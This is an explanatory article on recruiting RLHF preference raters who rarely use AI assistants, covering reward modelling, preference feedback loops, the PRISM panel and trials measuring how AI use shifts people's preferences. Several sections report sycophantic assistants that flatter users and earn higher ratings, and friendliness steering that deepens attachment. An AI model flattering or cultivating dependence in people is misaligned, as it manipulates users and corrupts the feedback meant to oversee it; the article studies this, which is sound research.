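# Recruiting preference raters who rarely use AI assistants

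## Why a developer might want raters who seldom use AI

Preference raters are people, paid or unpaid, who tell AI developers which of two or more model answers is better. Their choices help to set the tone, length and format of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many potential raters now use such assistants, and the answers they have read may have influenced their idea of what a good answer is. To get judgements that earlier models are less likely to have influenced, a developer could recruit raters who seldom or never use AI assistants.

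### From one choice to a trained assistant

Developers use raters' preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, then optimises the language model against the reward model. A reward model is usually a language model with its final stage altered to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Raters only choose between two answers, so the developer has to infer scores that would explain many such choices.

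The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula predicts that A will win about 69 comparisons in 100. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B, and training adjusts the scores more strongly when the penalty is larger. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

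If 69 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is 0.8. If 80 out of 100 choose A two years later, when shown the same two answers, the gap rises to 1.39. The problem is that the formula doesn't show why. People may have found out that answers like A are more useful, or they may have read so many answers like A that B now looks odd to them.

In the last step, the gap affects how the assistant behaves. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Developers have other training methods for tasks where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics. So a rater's habits affect how an assistant writes much more than its ability to do algebra.

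### The circle

A slight preference among raters can grow over two rounds of training. In the first round, raters lean slightly toward answers with headings and bullet points. The developer trains an assistant on their choices, and it uses this formatting far more consistently than any one rater favored it. Large numbers of people read such answers at work, and some of them come to expect the format. A data company then hires some of those readers to compare the next model's answers. They choose the formatted ones a little more often than the first group did, so the next reward model puts a wider gap between the scores of formatted and unformatted answers.

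The step most open to doubt is the claim that reading a model's answers changes what a person prefers. The direct test is to have people use an AI and measure their preferences afterwards. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used this test and reported a shift even among people who had not chosen to talk to an AI.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this feedback loop mathematically, though for beliefs rather than tastes. In their model, each person in a group tries to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy private measurements. A language model merges everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People double-count evidence because they treat the broadcast as independent, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. Their inflated confidence then feeds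 into the next merge. Qiu, He and colleagues argue that developers make a corresponding mistake when they treat preference data as a source that the model has not influenced.

This does harm when (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, where λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each person's estimate, λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the model's, and N − 1 is the number of people. The probability that people reach the truth is then zero, and the group grows more confident in something false. If the product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a huge user base does not necessarily push the product above 1.

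The same equations show what recruiting low-exposure raters would do. If the weights differ from person to person, the condition depends on the product of each person's two weights, summed over everyone. A person contributes to the loop only if the model learns from them and they learn from the model. With 100 raters and weights of 0.2 each way, the sum is 4, well over the threshold. Replacing 80 of them with people who never consult the model lowers it to 0.8. These numbers are invented, and taste has no true value to measure. Still, this is the clearest argument for the remedy, because it breaks the loop at the raters and leaves everyone else free to use AI as much as they like.

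Some of the evidence for the mathematics comes from a simulation with no human participants. Qiu and colleagues had 100 agents consult an "authority" that drew its views from the agents. The small language model GPT-4.1-Nano played each agent and the authority. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions came to cluster near one end of the scale.

The rest of the evidence is observational and comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with ChatGPT through a public mirror site over a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were, and looked for a sudden downward bend when the site switched to a newer GPT version. On their main measure, they found one at all three switches. The slower trends differed by model, with variety falling in GPT-4 conversations and rising in GPT-3.5-turbo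 ones. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed downward, but only two reached statistical significance. They call the results early-stage evidence, which seems right. The results are also limited as a guide to rater recruitment because the messages show what people typed to a chatbot, not which of two answers they would have picked.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a newer theoretical paper that models changes in taste directly. A simulated user chooses among a model's outputs by a rule that, for two outputs, is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model retrains on the chosen outputs, and the user's taste then moves a small step toward the average of what the model now produces. If the model trains only on chosen outputs, one kind of output takes over, and which kind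 depends on the starting point. In the paper's image experiment, a user who initially liked airplanes pushed the share of airplane pictures from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With a user who initially liked cats, cat pictures took over instead. When 90% of each training batch consisted of real photographs, spread evenly over ten categories, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

Low-exposure raters are only loosely analogous to the photographs in this experiment, because the photographs were outside *content*, and the user's taste kept drifting throughout. The theorem is also much weaker than the experiment makes it look. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single stable outcome only if the model's output makes up less than a billionth of the training mix, though Wei and colleagues say that their constants are worst-case ones. Changing how fast the user's taste moved altered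 the speed of the drift but did not prevent lock-in, because repeated selection narrows a model's output by itself. Even raters with fixed tastes would drive such a system toward whatever they liked best. On this account, recruiting low-exposure raters changes *which* habits come to dominate, and variety needs some other protection.

Changing preferences are a general problem for alignment methods, and nobody has a neat solution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences the AI can change. Each either invites unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Choosing different raters is attractive by comparison because a developer could simply do it.

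### Two kinds of exposure

The first developers to use RLHF on assistants had raters unexposed to them by default. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and before then hardly anyone outside the laboratories had used an assistant of this kind, so screening raters for chatbot use would have excluded almost nobody. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, came out two months before ChatGPT. It restricted its raters to native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree, and kept data only from those who passed 75% or more of its comprehension checks.

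That condition no longer holds. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study of people who had rated models for an earlier dataset, found that the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1% between November 2023 and September 2025.

Exposure to AI can be direct or ambient. Direct exposure is a person's own use of AI assistants, which a developer can measure by frequency, duration or the tasks involved. Ambient exposure is contact with AI-written text without using an assistant, such as reading a summary above search results, a colleague's email or a news article. Screening questions, which determine who can join a study, can cover direct exposure but hardly ambient exposure, because people often don't know whether AI wrote what they are reading. In practice, a low-exposure rater is someone whose direct exposure falls below a stated threshold. The raters of early 2022 had almost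 no exposure of either kind, but a non-user today, meaning a person who reports not using AI chatbots, has probably still read a good deal of chatbot prose.

Rating also exposes people to AI. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries; the median rater completed 26 conversations with models, and some completed many more. Commercial rating can be full-time work. Someone who had never used a chatbot before starting such a job, and has spent every workday since comparing model answers, is no longer a non-user in any relevant sense. A developer who wanted raters with little exposure to AI would have to cap the number of comparisons per person and keep recruiting new raters.

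### Four ways to do it

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats the selection of raters as a design decision in every RLHF pipeline, along with the instructions, the quality checks and the method of combining judgements. In some pipelines, raters stand in for the designers, who can test them against answers the designers have labelled themselves. In these pipelines a rater's own taste is just error, and previous exposure to AI assistants matters less. Recruiting raters who rarely use AI makes sense when the developer wants the raters' own views, which also raises the separate question of whose views the model should reflect.

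The strictest version recruits only non-users. It is the easiest to describe but has the smallest pool of potential raters. The developer also has to decide whether someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never went back counts as a non-user, since surveys differ on this.

The developer might instead set a ceiling on use, such as accepting anyone who has used an assistant less than once a month over the past year. More people would qualify, but the developer would have to assume that use below that level leaves a person's taste roughly unchanged.

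A developer could instead set quotas by level of use, recruiting set numbers of raters who never use AI, who use it monthly, and who use it daily. The developer can then see whether the groups choose differently before deciding what to do about it. However, quotas reduce the effect of exposure without removing it. Suppose that daily users prefer a formatted answer to a plain one 69 times in 100, while non-users split evenly. A pool with nine daily users for every non-user gives a score gap of 0.71 between the two answers. Equal quotas would reduce the gap to 0.38, and a pool of only non-users would reduce it to zero.

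The last option is to recruit as usual, record how much each rater uses AI, and adjust for it later. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, added participants' self-reported AI use, on an eight-point scale from never to daily, to its statistical models. Four of 71 estimates changed their level of significance, but none of the effects of the experimental conditions crossed the conventional 5% threshold. That study measured outcomes such as closeness and over-reliance, however, and the same adjustment would not work for paired comparisons. These depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, and a rater's AI use is the same for both answers, so adding it to both scores has no effect. The reward model would instead need terms that let the value of an answer's features, such as its length or bullet points, vary with the rater's AI use.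 The developer would then compute scores with use set to "never". This works only if the data include enough people who never use AI, so the developer would still have to recruit them.

All four versions raise the question of whether using AI shapes people's preferences or their preferences lead them to use AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who use AI tools at least weekly rated its AI conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did. Using AI may have led them to like such conversations, but it seems at least as likely that people who like them use AI more. If so, screening out users would remove people inclined to like these conversations, and the remaining raters' answers would not show what those people would have preferred if they had never used an assistant.

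The task also limits what these raters can express. Lambert, in the same book's chapter on preference data, explains that developers want comparisons between answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, and that the chosen answer is only the better of those offered. A rater who has never seen a chatbot can't choose a plain paragraph if both answers are full of headings. The developer would have to make sure that the pair includes a plain answer.

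### Who has proposed it

No published paper or preference dataset appears to have recruited raters because they seldom use AI, so low-exposure recruitment is best treated as a design under discussion. The nearest published practice is the opposite. *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024) had 53 people compare two voice assistants and selected them for familiarity with chatbots. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from an assistant's own users, which would make exposure close to universal among the raters. The risk it raises is that users may answer carelessly, since they have no particular reason to judge consistently. Researchers do sometimes record exposure for other purposes. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) did so with five annotators who were asked to spot AI-written text, and whose AI use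 ranged from never (one annotator) to daily (two).

Outsiders cannot tell whether large developers screen raters for AI use, either to favor frequent users or to exclude them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing earlier analyses, says that reports on major models virtually stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

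## The same raters in 2023 and 2025

Developers don't publish their screening records, so the best evidence on how fast non-users are disappearing comes from an academic panel. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people around the world rate language models at the end of 2023. The follow-up, *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them in September 2025. Both studies asked people how often they used AI and had them judge models' answers, so the panel shows AI use rising among people who have worked as preference raters.

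The panel also gives an argument against screening. Its members were using AI far more by 2025, yet nearly all still endorsed what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers asked them.

### How the studies worked

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. They sought 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop the countries where Prolific has the most workers from filling the sample. Participants came from 75 countries, though they all spoke English and the sample leaned White, Western and educated. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

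Participants took the survey before any contact with the study's models. They said how familiar they were with language models and whether they had used one directly, through something like ChatGPT, or indirectly, inside another product such as LinkedIn's post-writing tool. ChatGPT was a year old by then, and 84% had knowingly used a language model directly or indirectly, but only 7% reported using one every day. Participants also wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave, as if they were instructing it, which Kirk and colleagues call a "constitution". Almost two years later, the follow-up showed participants their statements again.

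The rating task consisted of six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to the person. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two alternative answers at every turn. People scored 68,371 answers this way, about 46 each. A developer can turn such scores into paired choices for training a reward model by treating an answer scored 80 as preferred to one scored 60.

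The follow-up paid £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average. It had four rounds, three on the themes from 2023 and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants sent one opening message to four models at once, without knowing which was which, and picked the answer they liked best. They went on talking to the models for at least two minutes, then ranked and scored all four. One model was a standard version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had trained two others on the 2023 scores, and they gave the fourth a description of the participant.

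### From 103 non-users to 11

*PRISM-X* compares the same 530 people at both dates. The numbers of people in the table are worked out from its percentages.

| | November 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a language model | 19.4% (103 people) | 2.1% (11 people) |
| Used one every day | 5.3% (28 people) | 32.3% (171 people) |
| Very familiar with them, by their own account | 25.3% (134 people) | 49.4% (262 people) |

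Over the 22 months, 76.0% of the panel began using AI more often and 4.0% less often. At least 92 of the 103 people who were non-users in 2023, or about nine in ten, no longer described themselves as non-users in 2025. A researcher who wanted to compare never-users with daily users would have had plenty of never-users but hardly any daily users in 2023. By 2025, never-users were in short supply instead.

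A developer would have to screen about 48,000 such panellists to find 1,000 non-users at a rate of 2.1%, up from about 5,200 at the 2023 rate. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eleven non-users. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 1.2% to 3.7%, so the developer might have to screen between 27,000 and 86,000 people.

Screening for non-users would cost fairly little. If a screening survey takes one minute and pays the follow-up's rate of £12 an hour, each reply costs 20p, and finding one non-user costs about £9.60 before platform fees. That is slightly less than the same person would earn for one 52-minute rating session. Finding enough people to screen is harder. A platform would need 48,000 people to recruit the first thousand raters, and as many again to replace those raters once the work had exposed them to AI.

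Finding raters like these who also resemble a wider population is even harder. The 530 returners came from 52 countries, and eleven people can represent at most eleven of them. Chile was the panel's fourth-largest national group, with 32 people, and at a rate of 2.1% a group that size would be expected to include fewer than one such rater.

The eleven people who said in 2025 that they had never used a language model were, strictly speaking, wrong, because the first study had required everyone in the panel to talk with language models in 2023. They may have forgotten the study or thought it didn't count. Others may have counted it, and so left the "never" group without having used a chatbot on their own. In that case the panel overstates how fast non-users disappear, and a fresh sample from Prolific would have contained more of them.

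The 970 people who didn't come back add further uncertainty. People who avoid AI have little reason to sign up for a second study of it, so non-users may look rarer than they are. However, the returners don't seem to have been unusually keen on AI in 2023, when 25.3% of them called themselves very familiar with language models, against 28% of the full sample. They were also somewhat older, with 26% aged 55 or over against 20%. These figures don't show how much the dropouts were using AI by 2025.

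The figure of 48,000 may be too high for a new sample in September 2025 and too low for one today, since another year has passed and use on this platform was rising quickly. It can't be used to estimate the number for the general public, because people who earn money through a website are unusually likely to come across new software.

### What people said they wanted

After all four rounds of the 2025 session, the researchers showed people their statements from 2023 and asked whether they still agreed. Of the 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed. Everyone could then edit their statement to match their current views, and 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average.

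To look for changes in subject matter, the researchers also had GPT-5.4, a language model, extract the topics from the old and new statements, and then sorted these into 20 clusters. Only the cluster for personalised guidance grew significantly, with the share of people asking for it rising from 42.2% to 49.8%. The clusters for writing style, professional tone and detailed explanations, which chatbots seem likely to influence, did not change significantly.

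This weakens the case for screening. At least 68% of the panel used AI more often and stood by what they had written. If two years of using chatbots had greatly changed people's ideas of what an AI should be like, more of them would presumably have rejected their old statements.

The result also has some bearing on people's first use of AI. Most of the panel had used a language model before the 2023 survey, so their original statements may already have reflected its influence. But 103 people wrote theirs before they had ever used one. Only 42 people in the whole panel did not endorse their statements. Even if all 42 were in this group, 59% of its members still agreed with what they had written, and the actual share is almost certainly higher.

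However, it was easy to agree. People knew they were reading their own words, they were near the end of a long paid session, and the instructions said they needn't edit anything if the answer still fitted. A harder test would have asked them to write a new statement first, then had someone judge how far the two differed without knowing which was older. The edits also suggest that people agreed rather loosely. Since 488 people agreed and 248 made edits, at least 206 did both. Some edits only tidied the wording, but the researchers' categories also include softening a rule, dropping one, and setting new limits on what the AI should do.

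The topic counts have a related weakness. Each 2025 statement is the rater's 2023 statement plus any edits, so the 282 people who edited nothing could hardly show a change on any topic. This makes the growth in personalised guidance look more substantial, because a net gain of about 40 people is small for a panel of 530 but fairly large for the 248 who made edits.

That growth might be an effect of exposure, since personalisation had become a standard feature of chatbots by 2025 and people may have started to want it once they had seen it. But the study itself may also have prompted participants to think about personalisation. Before they saw their old statements, they had judged how personalised the models seemed three times in each round, or twelve times in all.

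The larger problem is that the statements are too general to show the change that matters here. The main themes in 2023 were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Participants also scored the importance of particular qualities on a 100-point scale, and factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89. Few people would stop valuing factual answers after using ChatGPT for a year. Someone might well write the same statement asking for a "professional" assistant in both years, but picture a plain paragraph in 2023 and a page of headings in 2025.

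For some purposes, the statements are what a developer needs. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, replaces some human comparisons with written principles. If a developer wanted the public to help write those principles, this panel would provide little reason to exclude heavy AI users.

### What people chose

The 2023 study had already found that people's choices between answers do not always match what they say is important to them. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked how well the person's favorite model had done on qualities from the survey, such as being factual or well written, and how much each quality had mattered to the choice. These answers correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. The researchers suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the task design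 may partly explain the weak correlation.

The 2025 choices show a similar gap. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 57% higher odds that people would pick it. People also scored conversations higher when the model was more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them or agreed too readily. GPT-5.4 rated sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a score 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length. The association was about twice as large for specific, tailored content, so people also rewarded substance. Still, a developer who had read only the main themes of their statements would not have expected flattery to raise scores.

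Some evidence suggests that raters' choices held steady too. One model in the follow-up was trained on everyone's pooled 2023 scores. People picked its opening answer in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the standard Llama it was built from. So what raters rewarded in 2023 still appealed to the returning raters in 2025, when six times as many of them used AI every day.

But the trained model also wrote longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, its odds of winning this first choice were only 2% better than the standard model's. The preference that lasted from 2023 may have been little more than a liking for longer answers. The other trained model, which had also learned each person's own 2023 scores, kept a small advantage after the same adjustment, which hints that some individual tastes lasted too. These results don't rule out drift, because the trained models would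 still have won if the panel had grown fonder of long answers since 2023.

Both studies also gave heavy users almost no chance to show any preference they may have acquired from chatbots for long, structured answers. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words in 2023 and to be concise in 2025, when the standard Llama's opening answers averaged 306 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. Answers that short have no need for headings and little need for bullet points.

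### The missing comparison

For a developer, the most useful comparison would be between the choices of people who use AI a lot and those of people who hardly use it, but *PRISM-X* doesn't report one. Its statistical analyses of people's choices account for which model wrote the answer, the subject of the conversation and technical errors, and in some versions the length and style of the answer, but not how often the rater used AI. The appendix on AI use only tracks how use changed, and the appendix on the written statements compares the whole panel's statements from 2023 and 2025.

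Kirk and colleagues released the 2023 ratings with a pseudonymous profile of each rater, and they suggest that social scientists could use the dataset to study how exposure to language models affects public attitudes. About 16% of the 1,500 participants, or 240 people, had not knowingly used a language model before the survey. If they rated as many answers per person as the average participant, they scored about 11,000 answers. A developer could train one reward model on this group's ratings and another on those of weekly and daily users, then see where the models' scores differ.

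Using this archive would be much cheaper than recruiting non-users now, and its raters probably had less ambient exposure to AI than any non-user has today. But the answers are short and come from three-year-old models rather than the model a developer is training. Any disagreement between the two reward models would also be hard to interpret, because people who took up AI early may already have had different tastes.

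Going back to the same people would avoid part of this problem. In 2023, the returning raters together scored roughly 2,800 sets of opening answers. A third study could show them those sets again and check whether favorites had changed more among raters whose AI use had risen than among those whose use had stayed level.

A third study would have to allow for a lot of noise. In the 2025 session, people ranked four models and scored them a few minutes later, but they gave their top-ranked model the highest score only 68.8% of the time. About 31% of favorites could therefore change between 2023 and the new study even if nobody's taste had changed. The comparison group would also be small. Only about 106 people reported the same level of use in both years, and some of them may have been daily users all along. Even those who rarely used a chatbot will have read more AI-written text by 2025 than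 they had in 2023, so the study could detect the effect of direct exposure but would miss any change that ambient exposure had caused in both groups.

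## Trials that gave people AI and measured what they then preferred

People in the PRISM-X panel chose how much to use AI, as people do in any survey that compares users with non-users. Whatever led someone to use a chatbot may also affect which answers they like. To find out whether using AI changes preferences, researchers therefore have to decide who uses it.

Take again the daily users who pick a formatted answer over a plain one 69 times in 100, and the non-users who split evenly. The 19-point difference is the sum of two parts:

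(users now − the same users if they had never used AI) + (the same users if they had never used AI − non-users)

The first bracket is the effect of exposure, and the second is a difference in taste that existed before anyone used a chatbot. Both contain present users' counterfactual unexposed preference, which is what they would prefer if they had never used AI. No survey can measure it. Exposure would account for 7 of the 19 points if that preference were 62 in 100, and for none of them if it were 69.

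There is good evidence that people who are drawn to AI judge it differently. Outside experiments, these are the people who become users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports two experiments in which people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Of the 529 people who got an AI, the 358 who had wanted one enjoyed the conversation more and found it more empathic than the 171 who had wanted a person. Yet a language model that graded the transcripts rated the AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups.

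*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports something similar for songs. People with a more favorable general attitude to AI tended to like AI-generated music more (a correlation of 0.37). In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human author and one that an AI had written from a prompt. On quality, college-educated general readers preferred the AI's writing, while readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human's. The training may have changed their taste, or people with that taste may have chosen the training.

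Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses AI, people who already like formatted answers are equally likely to land in either group, so on average the two groups would have had the same preferences without it. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), an experiment on how people value AI-written text, justifies its design on the grounds that random assignment leaves prior AI experience and existing preferences unrelated to the treatment. However, all 117 of its participants had used AI before. Researchers can't undo earlier exposure, so recent trials measure the effect of *added* exposure, which may differ from the effect of someone's first hundred conversations.

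The trials also measure different things. Some measure whether a person would turn to an AI or to another human, and others measure how much a person likes a particular kind of assistant. A preference rater instead chooses between two AI answers. Someone may come to prefer ChatGPT to a friend for talking through a bad day without changing which kinds of answers they prefer.

### Choosing AI over a person

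After the five-minute conversations, people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted to talk to a human.

Most of this gap seems to have come from the group that talked to a stranger for five minutes. In that group, the share wanting an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Among people who talked to an AI for five minutes, the share rose only about two points, from 67.7%. The questions asked before and after the conversations were worded slightly differently.

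The same paper's longer trial, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, is better evidence about AI. Its 981 participants had an average age of 40, and almost half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Each participant talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke.

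Before and after the month, everyone said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and people could pick more than one. The table shows how many picked the chatbot.

| Conversations | Before | After | Change | Odds ratio against non-personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points | 3.03 |
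| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points | 2.25 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points | (comparison group) |

At the end of the month, 43.2% of the personal group and 19.0% of the non-personal group chose the chatbot. The odds (the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't) were therefore 0.761 and 0.235, a ratio of 3.24. The researchers' ratio of 3.03 is slightly lower because they adjusted for people's starting preference and for whether they typed or spoke. The share who chose the chatbot was 2.3 times as high in the personal group, so an odds ratio of 3 doesn't mean that three times as many people chose it. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are 2.09 to 4.38 for personal conversations and 1.55 to 3.25 for open-ended ones, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either result.

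The share of people who would choose a human also fell in the personal group, from 82.6% to 72.3%, but barely changed in the non-personal group.

The weak point is the difference in starting preferences, shown in the first column of the table. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but 31.6% of the personal group favored the chatbot at the start, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that wide well under 1% of the time. Dropout may explain it, since 930 of the 1,911 people who completed the opening survey are missing from the analysis, largely because they skipped daily tasks or later surveys. People who disliked telling a chatbot their troubles had more reason to quit if they were in the personal group. Those who stayed would then have leaned toward AI from the start, and perhaps have been more likely to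 warm to it further. Adjusting for starting preference corrects for the initial difference but not for any difference in how readily people warmed to AI.

The trial shows that the kind of AI use matters. All three groups used ChatGPT daily as assigned, but the non-personal group's preference hardly changed. A screening question about how often people use AI would put all three groups in the same category. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't compare people who use AI with people who don't.

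It's also unclear how much of the shift was a change in taste. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to the AI raised their rating of its emotional support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Those who had wanted a human ended up thinking as highly of the AI as its supporters had at the start. They may have learned that it was better at this than they expected. If so, a developer has no obvious reason to prefer the judgement they would have made without knowing that.

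Another trial varied the assistant's manner while everyone discussed personal matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. All three assistants used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and formatting.

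People generally remained more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It appeared early and persisted, so the later weeks seem to have added little. The weekly question was about the person's own assigned chatbot, so the group without AI can't serve as a comparison. The result therefore shows that one style of AI drew people toward it more than another did, but not what effect either had compared with no AI.

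### Liking a kind of assistant

A rater's choices depend more directly on which kinds of AI behavior they like. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied an assistant's friendliness by controlled amounts and followed people's reactions for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction:

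new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Relationship-seeking replies included humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the person. The researchers then applied the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, labeled λ. The model was very friendly at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Users also find it harder to talk a model out of its assigned manner when that manner is set by steering rather than by written instructions.

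In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults each talked to one version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday, then rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was on 100-point scales. In the first session, they rated the friendly versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because, with repeated use, ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Friendliness made no significant difference to how helpful people found the assistant, either on average or over time.

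People's attachment, by contrast, grew. Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the desire for more. To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how far they agreed that they were sad their conversations were over. Agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with friendlier versions of the assistant. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant. For 23% of participants, wanting grew while liking declined.

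At the end of the month, people who had talked to a friendly version rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjustment for their starting answers. In a parallel study of 1,506 other people who had a single session, friendliness made no significant difference to their intentions a month later. The contrast suggests that a lasting effect takes more than one session, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

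Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness level (λ) of about 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28.

The decline in liking complicates the case for recruiting raters who have hardly used an assistant, because they resemble participants in their first session, when friendliness had its biggest advantage. Kirk and colleagues argue that the short encounters developers use for training lead them to overestimate how much people will like friendly behavior in the long run. For an assistant meant for daily use, ratings from week four may be a better guide than those from day one. A developer who recruits low-exposure raters might avoid tastes that people have acquired from AI, but end up rewarding behavior that makes a good first impression.

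This objection depends on whether participants tired of AI in general or only of this assistant. A third of them had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They may have tired only of this assistant, in which case experienced raters would be won over by a new one as easily as inexperienced raters. The remedy would then be to collect ratings after longer use, regardless of the raters' experience.

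The way people used the rating scale may also have changed. Each person used only one version and may have begun to judge it against what they had come to expect. After a month with a cold assistant, a score of 60 could mean "good for this assistant". If Kirk and colleagues had shown participants a friendly answer beside a cold one, participants might still have picked the friendly one as often as on the first day.

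People's opinion of an assistant can also rise with use. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points a session, and their sense of closeness to it rose by 0.15. The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure. But they randomly assigned only the kind of personalisation, and everyone in the analysis had all five sessions, so there was no comparison group with less exposure. Each day also had its own topic. Ratings of how appropriate the answers were stayed flat, so people weren't simply giving higher marks for everything.

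### Choosing between two answers

None of these trials had people compare two unlabelled answers after weeks of exposure. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The researchers did not offer the same choice to the people who had just spent three weeks with one assistant, so they could not tell whether exposure affects it. Kirk and colleagues had people rank several versions side by side, but only in the preliminary study.

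Other experiments used comparisons but varied something other than exposure. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people saw pairs of texts, one human-written and one AI-written, and said which was easier to read. They picked the AI-written text in about 70% of pairs, and feedback on which texts were AI-written made no significant difference, so learning to recognise AI prose evidently didn't stop people from finding it readable. But raters judge more than readability, and a few minutes of feedback is very different from years of reading chatbot output.

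*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) looked for changes within a single session. Its 94 participants compared answers as text or audio, and their average rating stayed level from the first trials to the last. This is weak evidence that their preferences were stable, because the average would also stay level if a rater began to score long answers five points higher and short ones five points lower.

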